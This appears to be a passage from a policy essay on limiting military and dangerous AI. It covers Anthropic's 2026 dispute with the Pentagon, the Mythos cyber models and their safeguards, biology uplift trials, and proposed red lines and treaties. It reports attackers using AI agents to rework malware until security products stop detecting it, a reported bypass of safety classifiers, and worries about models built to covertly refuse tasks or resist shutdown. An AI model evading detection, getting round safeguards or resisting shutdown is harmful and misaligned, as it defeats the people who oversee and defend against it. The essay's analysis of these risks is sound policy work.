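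The line is also simpler. Biden and Xi did not need to define an autonomous weapon or decide what counts as selecting a target, because they were discussing one decision that very few people can make. They also did not need Russia's consent, which they would have needed at the CCW.

The two countries' promise does not provide for verification. Neither has to let the other examine its launch systems, and it is hard to imagine either agreeing to that. The promise is political, so a later leader could drop it. Each side has to rely on the other's wish to stay in charge of its own arsenal, which is probably safer than relying on an enemy not to switch a drone to automatic.

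The statement by Biden and Xi leaves a large gap because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 pledge by the United States, Britain and France covers actions critical to "informing" a decision as well as carrying it out. Cleobury notes that armed forces increasingly use AI to support nuclear command and communications. Under the Biden-Xi statement, a president with a few minutes to respond to an AI system's warning of an attack would still count as being in control, even if the warning was false.

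## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of a general model

Diplomats at the CCW have been trying to restrict a kind of weapon. In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, tried to keep two restrictions on what the US military could do with a general-purpose model it was already using. The government responded by cutting the company off, and two courts have disagreed about whether that was legal.

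### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Defense Department has had special versions called Claude Gov. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), military customers could use Claude for more than the public could, including offensive cyber operations, but the terms always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The government did not at first call these restrictions a security risk. The department gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

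That autumn the department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two. Its chief executive explained why in a public statement on 26 February, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026).

Amodei argued that surveillance law has fallen behind AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of each person's life, across the whole population. A promise to follow the law would therefore not prevent this kind of surveillance.

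His objection to fully autonomous weapons was mostly about reliability. He wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's frontier models are not reliable enough to run them and the necessary guardrails don't exist. He had offered to help the department make the models more reliable, but it had not accepted. His refusal to allow this use works like a very small moratorium. It would end once the models and guardrails were good enough, though he gave no test for either.

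Anthropic's refusal over autonomous weapons is also much weaker than what campaigners against those weapons want. Amodei called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy. Anthropic also refused to allow its model to be used for surveillance, but a moratorium on weapons would not cover that, since surveillance is not a weapon.

### The government's response

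On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree.

Hegseth said that if Anthropic did not comply, he would label it a "supply chain risk", which would exclude it from military work. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

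Amodei refused. On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

The risk assessment behind it was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract. The day after Hegseth signed, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

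### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two different procurement laws.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on sabotage of military computer systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | 26 March: for Anthropic, blocking the government's orders for the time being | 8 April: for the government, leaving the designation in force |
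| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most of its claims | 25 September: for the government, by 2 to 1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond first. She also held that Anthropic did not fit the law, which is aimed at adversaries who might sabotage a system or secretly tamper with it, not at suppliers who openly argue about their contracts. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its argument that it could not trust Anthropic.

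The Washington judges were more willing to accept that argument. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao said of Claude, "This is a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the majority opinion that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security tasks that the contract allowed (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented over the law's definition of a supply chain risk (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

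The majority's fear has some basis. A company with strong views could train the next version of its model to refuse certain tasks, and testers might not notice. But any AI supplier could do this, and there was little evidence that Anthropic would. It had said openly what it would not allow, and it had offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

Both rulings stand for now. Under the 2018 law, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, while Lin's ruling covers the wider boycott and the orders to other agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) wrongly stated that the April decision in Washington undid the California injunction. Lin noted in August that the government had been complying with the injunction for more than five months.

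On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

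### The same model for reports, targets and drones

The lawsuits are about procurement, and neither court had to decide whether Anthropic's two limits were workable. A limit on weapons is hard to apply to a model like Claude because the model does much the same thing in permitted and forbidden uses.

Suppose an intelligence analyst asks a model to summarise a day of drone footage and intercepted calls, identify which vehicles probably belong to the enemy, and rank them by importance. An officer reads the list and approves ten attacks. A month later, somebody connects the list directly to a group of drones, which attack without waiting for the officer. Anthropic's terms forbid only the last arrangement, although the model's work has hardly changed. The main changes are to the software around the model and the removal of the requirement that a person approve the attacks.

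Military software already combines these jobs. Simmons-Edler and colleagues' survey of military AI uses one label, "command, targeting, report synthesis", for a group of systems that includes Defense Llama, an American military version of Meta's language model. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a Palantir product that combines data from satellites, radar and social media. Users can ask it questions in plain English. Palantir says it can alert them automatically when conditions they have chosen are met; such an alert could also be sent to a weapon.

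The Congressional Research Service found no public evidence that the Pentagon uses Claude, or any other frontier model, inside an autonomous weapon. A large language model would be poorly suited to steering a small drone in its last few seconds, so the military would more likely run one in a data centre to choose targets for many drones. The research service cites reports that the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic's refusal on weapons therefore mainly concerned possible future uses and did not cover the most important current ones.

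One way to resolve the dispute would be to use separate models for military and commercial purposes. In 2024 Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker suggested that this may be necessary because armed forces' reliance on commercial models creates dangers of its own. Developers train these models on people's personal data, which can then help an army find and target people, and an enemy can tamper with the public data used to train them.

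Separate military models would also make a weapons moratorium easier to apply, because inspectors would have a distinct product to look for. But they would be expensive. The Pentagon buys commercial models because companies have already paid to develop them, and a separate military model would probably be worse than those for years. Claude Gov is a partial step toward separation, since it is dedicated to national security users but is still a general-purpose model.

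### A limit the supplier cannot check

Even a clear limit would be hard for Anthropic to enforce. Judge Lin described the two restrictions as purely contractual. Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, and it cannot alter or shut down a model running on the department's systems. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

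These facts helped Anthropic in court. Michael's memo had warned that the company might disable Claude during a battle, but the government later dropped that claim and raised concerns about sabotaged updates instead. The same facts also make the restrictions look weak, because if an officer had broken them in a classified operation, Anthropic would probably have found out only through the press, if at all.

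A supplier can get into trouble just for asking how its model is used. The government complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in one operation. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and there is no evidence that the company tried to stop it. Michael's memo still listed the question among the reasons for treating Anthropic as a risk. States face the same difficulty with arms inspections, since a state that tries to check on another may appear to be spying or preparing to interfere.

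The company could instead build the limits into the model so that it refuses forbidden requests, but this can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A model that refuses to plan autonomous attacks might also refuse to help an officer plan a defence against such an attack. The model would have to infer the operator's intent from text that the operator could easily reword.

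Exceptions to the limits are also difficult to handle. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the department at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. If that account is right, the military's objection is understandable, because an operation may not be able to wait for a supplier's approval.

### What competitors agreed to

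A contract binds only the companies that sign it. In July 2025 the department gave Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI agreements the same size as Anthropic's. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, described the military's relationship with all four companies as intimate, based on records that The Intercept sued to obtain.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a memo to his staff, published by The Information, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He was attacking a rival that had just taken his customer, so his memo is weak evidence about the safeguards. A technical safeguard could in principle be better than a contractual limit that nobody can check. Still, Hegseth's January order required "any lawful use" in all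 the department's AI contracts, which left competitors little room to insist on the limits Anthropic had wanted.

The Pentagon's chief technology officer said that 90% of the department's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic by September (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). The shift shows how quickly a large customer can replace a supplier that holds out alone, though it does not show that any other company's model now runs an autonomous weapon or watches Americans. Some employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google disliked the shift and filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities.

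The government did not replace Anthropic everywhere. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it offered for cyber defence, and journalists soon reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying it. A supplier has far more bargaining power when no competitor sells an equally good product.

### Who should decide

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders should decide how the country fights, within the law. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that authority over the military belongs to the commander-in-chief, not a technology company, as Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported.

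This position has considerable merit. Voters can remove a president, but they have no say over who runs Anthropic. A different company might refuse to let the military use its model for something most people consider essential. If every supplier wrote its own rules, soldiers would also have to remember what each model could be used for.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the military had no interest in it, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (DW). If so, accepting Anthropic's limits on these two uses would have changed little in practice. The department may reasonably have objected on principle to a supplier setting limits, or it may have wanted to keep the option of such uses in the future.

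Anthropic accepted more of the Pentagon's argument than Hegseth implied. Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that it may choose contractors who suit it better. Lin agreed that the department was free to pick another supplier. A company that refuses a sale has no veto as long as the buyer can go elsewhere, as the Pentagon did.

The better reply is that "lawful" uses can include weapons with no human in the loop. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is still Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. It permits such weapons, subject to approval and to its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to the Congressional Research Service, a commander can meet that standard by assessing the situation and deciding to launch the weapon. Parnell's promise of "human involvement" therefore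 does not rule out the weapons that Amodei refused to supply, because a human is nearly always involved in launching them.

The directive is also the department's own policy, so the department can change it without Congress's consent. It must notify Congress of any change within 30 days, and Congress receives yearly reports on the approval and use of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. Congress has passed no law on how the department uses AI models or how reliable they must be, so in this area "all lawful uses" comes close to meaning any use the department allows itself.

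The Pentagon is right that a company's terms of service are a poor way to make military policy, but its argument that elected government should decide supports giving the decision to Congress at least as much as to the defense secretary. Congress could write the directive into law or refuse to fund certain uses, and either step would bind the department whichever company's model it bought. Campaigners want a treaty because neither step would bind other countries.

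### Earlier pledges by Google and OpenAI

Google set limits on weapons work before Anthropic did. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew its contract and published principles that ruled out weapons, other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms.

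Maven continued without Google, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues list it among the systems the American military has deployed. The pledge's wording also did not clearly cover the general-purpose models that came later. Injuring people is not their main purpose, so Google could arguably have sold one to an army without breaking the pledge.

Google removed the list of forbidden uses in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, co-wrote the post explaining its new approach, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. He had signed the 2015 letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons.

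OpenAI changed its rules a year before Google. Until January 2024, its usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. The company then deleted that phrase but kept a rule against using its models to develop weapons or harm people. It said it wanted to allow work such as cyber defence. By the end of the year, it had agreed to work with Anduril, an arms manufacturer, on systems for stopping hostile drones. These systems are defensive and may save soldiers' lives, but most people would call something that shoots down a drone a weapon.

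Anthropic had also relaxed its terms for military customers. All three companies started with broad restrictions and narrowed them as military work became more attractive and the models more useful. Unlike the other two, Anthropic kept its last two restrictions, at a serious cost. It told the court that the government's orders could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars if they took effect again.

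A voluntary pledge is easier to adopt than a treaty because a company can make one quickly, without persuading countries such as Russia to agree. But the company can drop the pledge just as quickly, and outsiders may not respect it while it lasts. Researchers linked to the Chinese army built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, from a version of Llama, which Meta had released for others to download. Meta said this broke its rules, but it could not take the model back.

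### Laws that exempt the armed forces

Anthropic tried to allow general use of its model but forbid two military or security uses. AI laws often do roughly the opposite, regulating civilian uses and exempting the armed forces.

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because of the word "exclusively", a company that sells the same general-purpose model to banks and to an army still has to meet the Act's requirements for the model. The army's own use of it is exempt. For example, the Act treats software that ranks job applicants as high-risk and imposes duties on its makers and users, but it would not apply if an army used similar software to rank people for attack.

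The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, is a binding treaty meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cover matters relating to national defence, and it lets countries exempt activities that protect their national security.

Governments have understandable reasons for these exemptions. EU countries want to keep control over defence, and a regulator that inspected military software would learn secrets. The laws of war still apply to military uses of AI, but they cover testing models and documenting their failures in much less detail than the AI Act does.

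The exemptions matter for a broad moratorium too. If a law stopped companies from training more capable models but copied the EU's exemption, a defence ministry could go on training them. It would probably hire the same companies, since they have the staff and the data centres. The most dangerous models might then come from secret projects, where outside researchers could not examine them. The 2023 letter avoided this problem on paper by addressing "all AI labs", and Yudkowsky refused any exception for governments or militaries. A legislature that wanted the same result would have to state that the law covers the armed forces, contrary to the usual practice.

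## Biological and cyber capabilities in general-purpose models

The Pentagon told Anthropic it wanted Claude for military work. A general-purpose model can also become useful for attacks without anyone intending it. A company might train a model to write better software and answer scientists' questions, then discover that it is also good at breaking into computers or could help somebody make a pathogen. A moratorium on weapons would not cover this model, because nobody has built a weapon.

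### Why the same skill finds and exploits flaws

Intruders often get into a computer through a flaw in its software, such as a program mishandling unexpected input. Security testers and attackers both look for these flaws by studying a program, guessing where it might fail and trying to make it fail. Testers often have to build a demonstration to prove that a flaw is real, and the demonstration may already be most of an attack. Their work differs only after that point, when testers help to write a fix and attackers break in.

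A software fix can help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was and many users are slow to install it. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic found that its Mythos model took 31 minutes to write a working attack on a publicly known flaw in Windows.

Anthropic announced the first of these models, Mythos Preview, in April 2026. The programmer Simon Willison described it as a general-purpose model similar to Claude Opus 4.6 (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026), and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a "striking leap" in its scores on many benchmarks. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks.

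Defenders have made good use of the same skill. In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, the company wrote that it and about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. It gave these figures for serious flaws in them:

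| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical severity | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

The 530 reported flaws include some that nobody had checked first, because some maintainers asked for unchecked reports. Maintainers had fixed about one in seven. Part of the backlog was temporary, since maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public and the project was only weeks old. But several told Anthropic that they were overloaded, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Organisations that maintain their own code can move faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model.

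These numbers complicate the case for halting development once a model becomes good at hacking. The flaws were in the software before anyone trained Mythos, and a halt would have left them there for someone else to find. But if attackers get similar models before maintainers catch up, they can exploit the flaws that are still waiting to be fixed. Whether a halt would have made people safer depends mostly on whether it would also have stopped whoever might supply attackers with such models, which a halt by Anthropic alone could not have done.

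### Project Glasswing

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale and offered it through Project Glasswing to organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could fix their products before attackers had anything comparable. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026) reports that about 150 organisations received the preview. In its May report, Anthropic wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model.

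On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable, separate AI systems called classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. Approved defenders could use Mythos 5, which did not divert cybersecurity requests. Anthropic reported that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards without finding a method that worked on everything, although the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

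Soon after the release, the US government learned of a technique for bypassing the safeguards and imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. By 27 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had cleared Mythos 5 for trusted defenders but not Fable 5 for the public (Constantin (2026), in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). Both models were back by 1 July, after what Ticong (2026), in *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review*, calls a cyber review. A new classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases (Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

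A government imposed this halt because of a model's dangerous abilities, and it took effect within weeks. It stopped people from using the model, but Anthropic could still develop better ones. On 1 September the company published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again one model in two forms, and called the model its most capable yet. A broad moratorium might have prevented that model, depending on where its limit was set, while a weapons moratorium would have allowed it.

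Restricting access has advantages over either moratorium because one company can do it without waiting for a treaty, and defenders can still use the models. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set out three levels of access for security professionals, while the ordinary versions of its models continued to block most cyber work. Axios reports that OpenAI also reserves unrestricted use of its cyber-capable models for vetted researchers and partners.

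The protection is probably temporary, though. Anthropic expected many other companies to develop models as capable as Mythos Preview soon, and a thief who copied the model could run it without the classifiers. Restricted access helps most if defenders use the time to fix their software, and the May figures show that they had much left to fix.

### Attacks with less capable models

Attackers have not needed the strongest models. In the operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, they used its weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, according to the company's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger models, Fable and Mythos.

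One attacker, whom Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe. When security products detected the attacker's malicious software, AI agents revised it until it was no longer detected. Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment, broke into one software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also collected login credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. Anthropic concluded that lone attackers could now run campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

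Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations as well as for preparation.

These cases are good evidence that AI helps attackers, but not of how many attacks it causes. Anthropic sees only what its own customers do, chose the most notable cases for its report, and analyzed only accounts it had enough detail on. The absence of Mythos from the cases may mean that the restrictions worked, or that criminals were doing well enough without it. Either way, a broad moratorium that left existing models in use, as most proposals would, could not have prevented these attacks. It could only keep better models from both attackers and defenders.

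### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

Several AI companies have published frameworks that list dangerous abilities and commit the company to some response if a model acquires one. The companies usually measure biological danger by "uplift", meaning how much more someone can do with the model than with other sources, such as a search engine.

OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, has two levels. A model reaches the "high" level in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At the "critical" level, which includes helping an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, the company needs safeguards even during development. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a September 2025 appeal for international limits on AI, points out that the framework also requires OpenAI to "halt further development"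 if a model passes the critical level in cyberattacks before the company has specified good enough safeguards.

In practice, passing a threshold has led to more safeguards rather than a halt. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 gave novices notable help in planning how to acquire biological weapons. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that this finding contributed to Anthropic's decision to place the model in a stricter safety category. The company still released the model, with stronger protections.

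Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. With Fable 5, the company was no longer certain that this was enough, so it arranged for a weaker model to answer most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones. It planned to give selected researchers a version without this restriction. The restriction hinders medical research considerably, but much less than not having the model at all would.

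Some developers compare a new model with those already available. The AI company Reflection tested whether its Beam model gave a novice more help than Kimi K3, another company's model, in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection acknowledges that the trial was small, produced no statistically significant result and included no laboratory work. The comparison makes some sense because holding back a model protects few people if attackers can get equal help elsewhere. But if every company compares its model only with the latest release, each can add a little danger without passing its own threshold.

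### How much models help novices

The largest public laboratory test so far found that access to language models had little effect on novices' performance. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet plus leading language models with the safety classifiers switched off (77 people). The participants worked without human help for 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

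Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and generally got further before failing. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (less likely with AI) to 2.62.

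A reanalysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio makes it less convincing that AI cannot replace hands-on skill. The paper, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), looked at a step where participants chose materials and a method before starting their laboratory work. The original analysis implied that 56 people in the AI group had chosen correctly. Their notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable combination, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. Many of the failures that looked like clumsiness may therefore have begun with bad advice from the models.

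Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The 41% success rate they report is still an upper estimate of what better advice would achieve, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more skilled at laboratory work. It also does not show how the AI group would then have compared with the internet group. A new trial with current models would be much more informative than further argument about the old one.

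On tasks that need only a computer, AI's effect was already large in 2025. Zhang and colleagues gave novices difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for some, and found that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information. The study was small, with groups of 10 and 47 people, and being able to answer questions about a virus does not show that someone can make one.

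Researchers disagree about how reassuring that distinction should be. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) says that people with some university training in biology may also gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Trials that test only complete beginners would not measure this larger gain.

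Anthropic's September report describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for advanced biology that might help someone develop weapons. The company banned the accounts, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. The work could have had a legitimate purpose, so the cases do not show that anyone was building a weapon. In October the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) also reports that the AI Security Institute had found that models were improving on biology questions but still struggled to carry out a complete DNA design task.

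### Leaving hazardous material out of training

Developers might avoid the problem by never teaching a model dangerous biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtering text on hazardous biology out of the training data for fairly small language models. The filtered models knew much less about these subjects but did no worse on others, and considerable further training on the missing material did not fully restore the knowledge. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, and today's agents can look things up.

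Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to predict how genetic changes would affect a virus used in gene therapy, a skill that could also help someone design a dangerous virus. The company had not explicitly trained its models for this task, yet Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models. This suggests that good general reasoning can make up for some missing specialist training. It does not prove that filtering training data would fail, because the models' training data may have contained plenty of relevant biology.

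Filtering training data is even less useful in cybersecurity. A developer could remove hacking manuals, but a model that can repair ordinary code would still have much of the ability an attacker needs.

### Red lines as a middle option

Capability thresholds could be a compromise between a moratorium on weapons and one on all more capable AI. Governments would let development continue until a model acquires a specific dangerous ability, then require a halt. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the best-known appeal for international limits of this kind, asks governments to agree on clear and verifiable red lines by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed it at its launch, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and more than 300 have now signed.

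The organisers define red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours of AI that are too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. They offer examples but do not insist on any of them:

| Subject | What the example would prohibit |
|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Deploying and using weapons to kill people without meaningful human control |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Deploying AI that helps people develop them |
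| Cyberattacks | Uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure |
| Self-replication | Developing or deploying AI that can copy or greatly improve itself without human authorisation |
| Shutdown | Developing AI that people cannot immediately shut down if they lose control of it |

The weapons example is a narrow restriction. The examples on mass destruction and cyberattacks restrict only what developers may release, so a company could still train a model with these capabilities and use it internally. Only the examples on self-replication and shutdown would stop development. People who sign the same call may therefore want quite different restrictions.

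Red lines have several advantages. They target the danger itself, so they could cover a small model that helps design weapons and exempt a huge one that does not. Rival governments might accept them because neither side benefits from an engineered pandemic. They would also address a weakness in the companies' frameworks, which currently let each company choose its own thresholds and set them too high or set none.

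The main difficulty is that dangerous abilities tend to develop alongside useful ones. Mythos became better at hacking as part of a general advance, and a ban on building models with its cyber skills would probably also have blocked much better programming assistants. A red line on development could therefore become a broad moratorium that starts at an unpredictable time. A red line on release can target dangerous uses more narrowly, because classifiers can block some requests and allow others, but Fable's first weeks on the market showed how attackers might get around them.

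The wording of the cyber line is also a problem. The campaign's website now gives examples of what it should cover, including finding and exploiting unknown flaws faster than defenders can fix them. In May, Mythos Preview was already finding flaws faster than open-source maintainers could repair them. Glasswing was not an uncontrolled release, so it would presumably have been legal. It is much less clear whether Fable 5 was "uncontrolled" before the government intervened.

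Readers raised similar objections when discussing the launch of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. One asked how a ban on self-improvement would treat laboratories that already use AI to write code and evaluate models. If the ban covered only fully autonomous work, a company could comply by having a person approve every step without reading it. An organiser suggested that an international body modelled on the nuclear inspectorate could examine companies. Inspections would help verify compliance, but inspectors would still need to know how much human involvement was enough.

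Developers also cannot measure most of these abilities until they have a trained model to test. By then, somebody could steal a dangerous model or use it inside the company. Careful measurement is slow. Hong and colleagues ran their trial in the summer of 2025 and published it the following February, and the reanalysis that changed the interpretation of its results came out in November 2026. A researcher at the testing organisation METR who worked on the trial wrote that in-depth studies often don't fit into commercial release cycles (METR (2026)).

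*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the standard questions in quicker tests no longer reveal much about what new models can do, though some harder ones still do. Companies can also decide who tests their models before release. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had left out the AI Security Institute for the first time.

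Capability limits can still be useful. Developers can test a model at intervals during training as well as at the end, and governments could set the limit well below the level they fear. A model that crossed the limit could then trigger a halt on training anything stronger, although it would be too late to prevent that model. But the lower governments set the limit, the more harmless development they would stop.

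They would also need to agree in advance on the tests, who runs them and what result requires a halt. Governments have already endorsed some of the campaign's other examples. The United States and China agree that humans should control nuclear weapons, and all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, have adopted a recommendation against using AI for mass surveillance and social scoring. But these limits cover how people use AI, so applying them doesn't require measuring a model's abilities. On capabilities, the campaign reports six workshops in five countries and contact with diplomats from more than twenty, but it does not report the enforceable international agreement it wants.

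A limit on training compute avoids the timing problem because a developer can calculate the compute before training begins, but compute is a much weaker indicator of what the finished model can do.

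## A draft treaty to stop training more capable AI

Developers can calculate how much compute a training run will need before they start it, and the most detailed proposal for a broad moratorium relies on this. The proposal is a 15-article draft treaty that four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's institute, published in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They wanted to show how governments could carry out a prohibition that many prominent people had called for the month before.

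### The superintelligence statement

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published that call in October 2025. It is one sentence long, and asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would stay in place until two conditions hold:

1. "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
2. "strong public buy-in"

Tens of thousands of people signed, a more varied group than in 2023. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Hinton and Bengio alongside the broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired head of the US armed forces and Prince Harry. Stuart Russell, who had also signed the 2023 letter, said the new proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.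 It is still a moratorium, but it does not specify any work that a company would have to stop today, which probably made it easier to sign.

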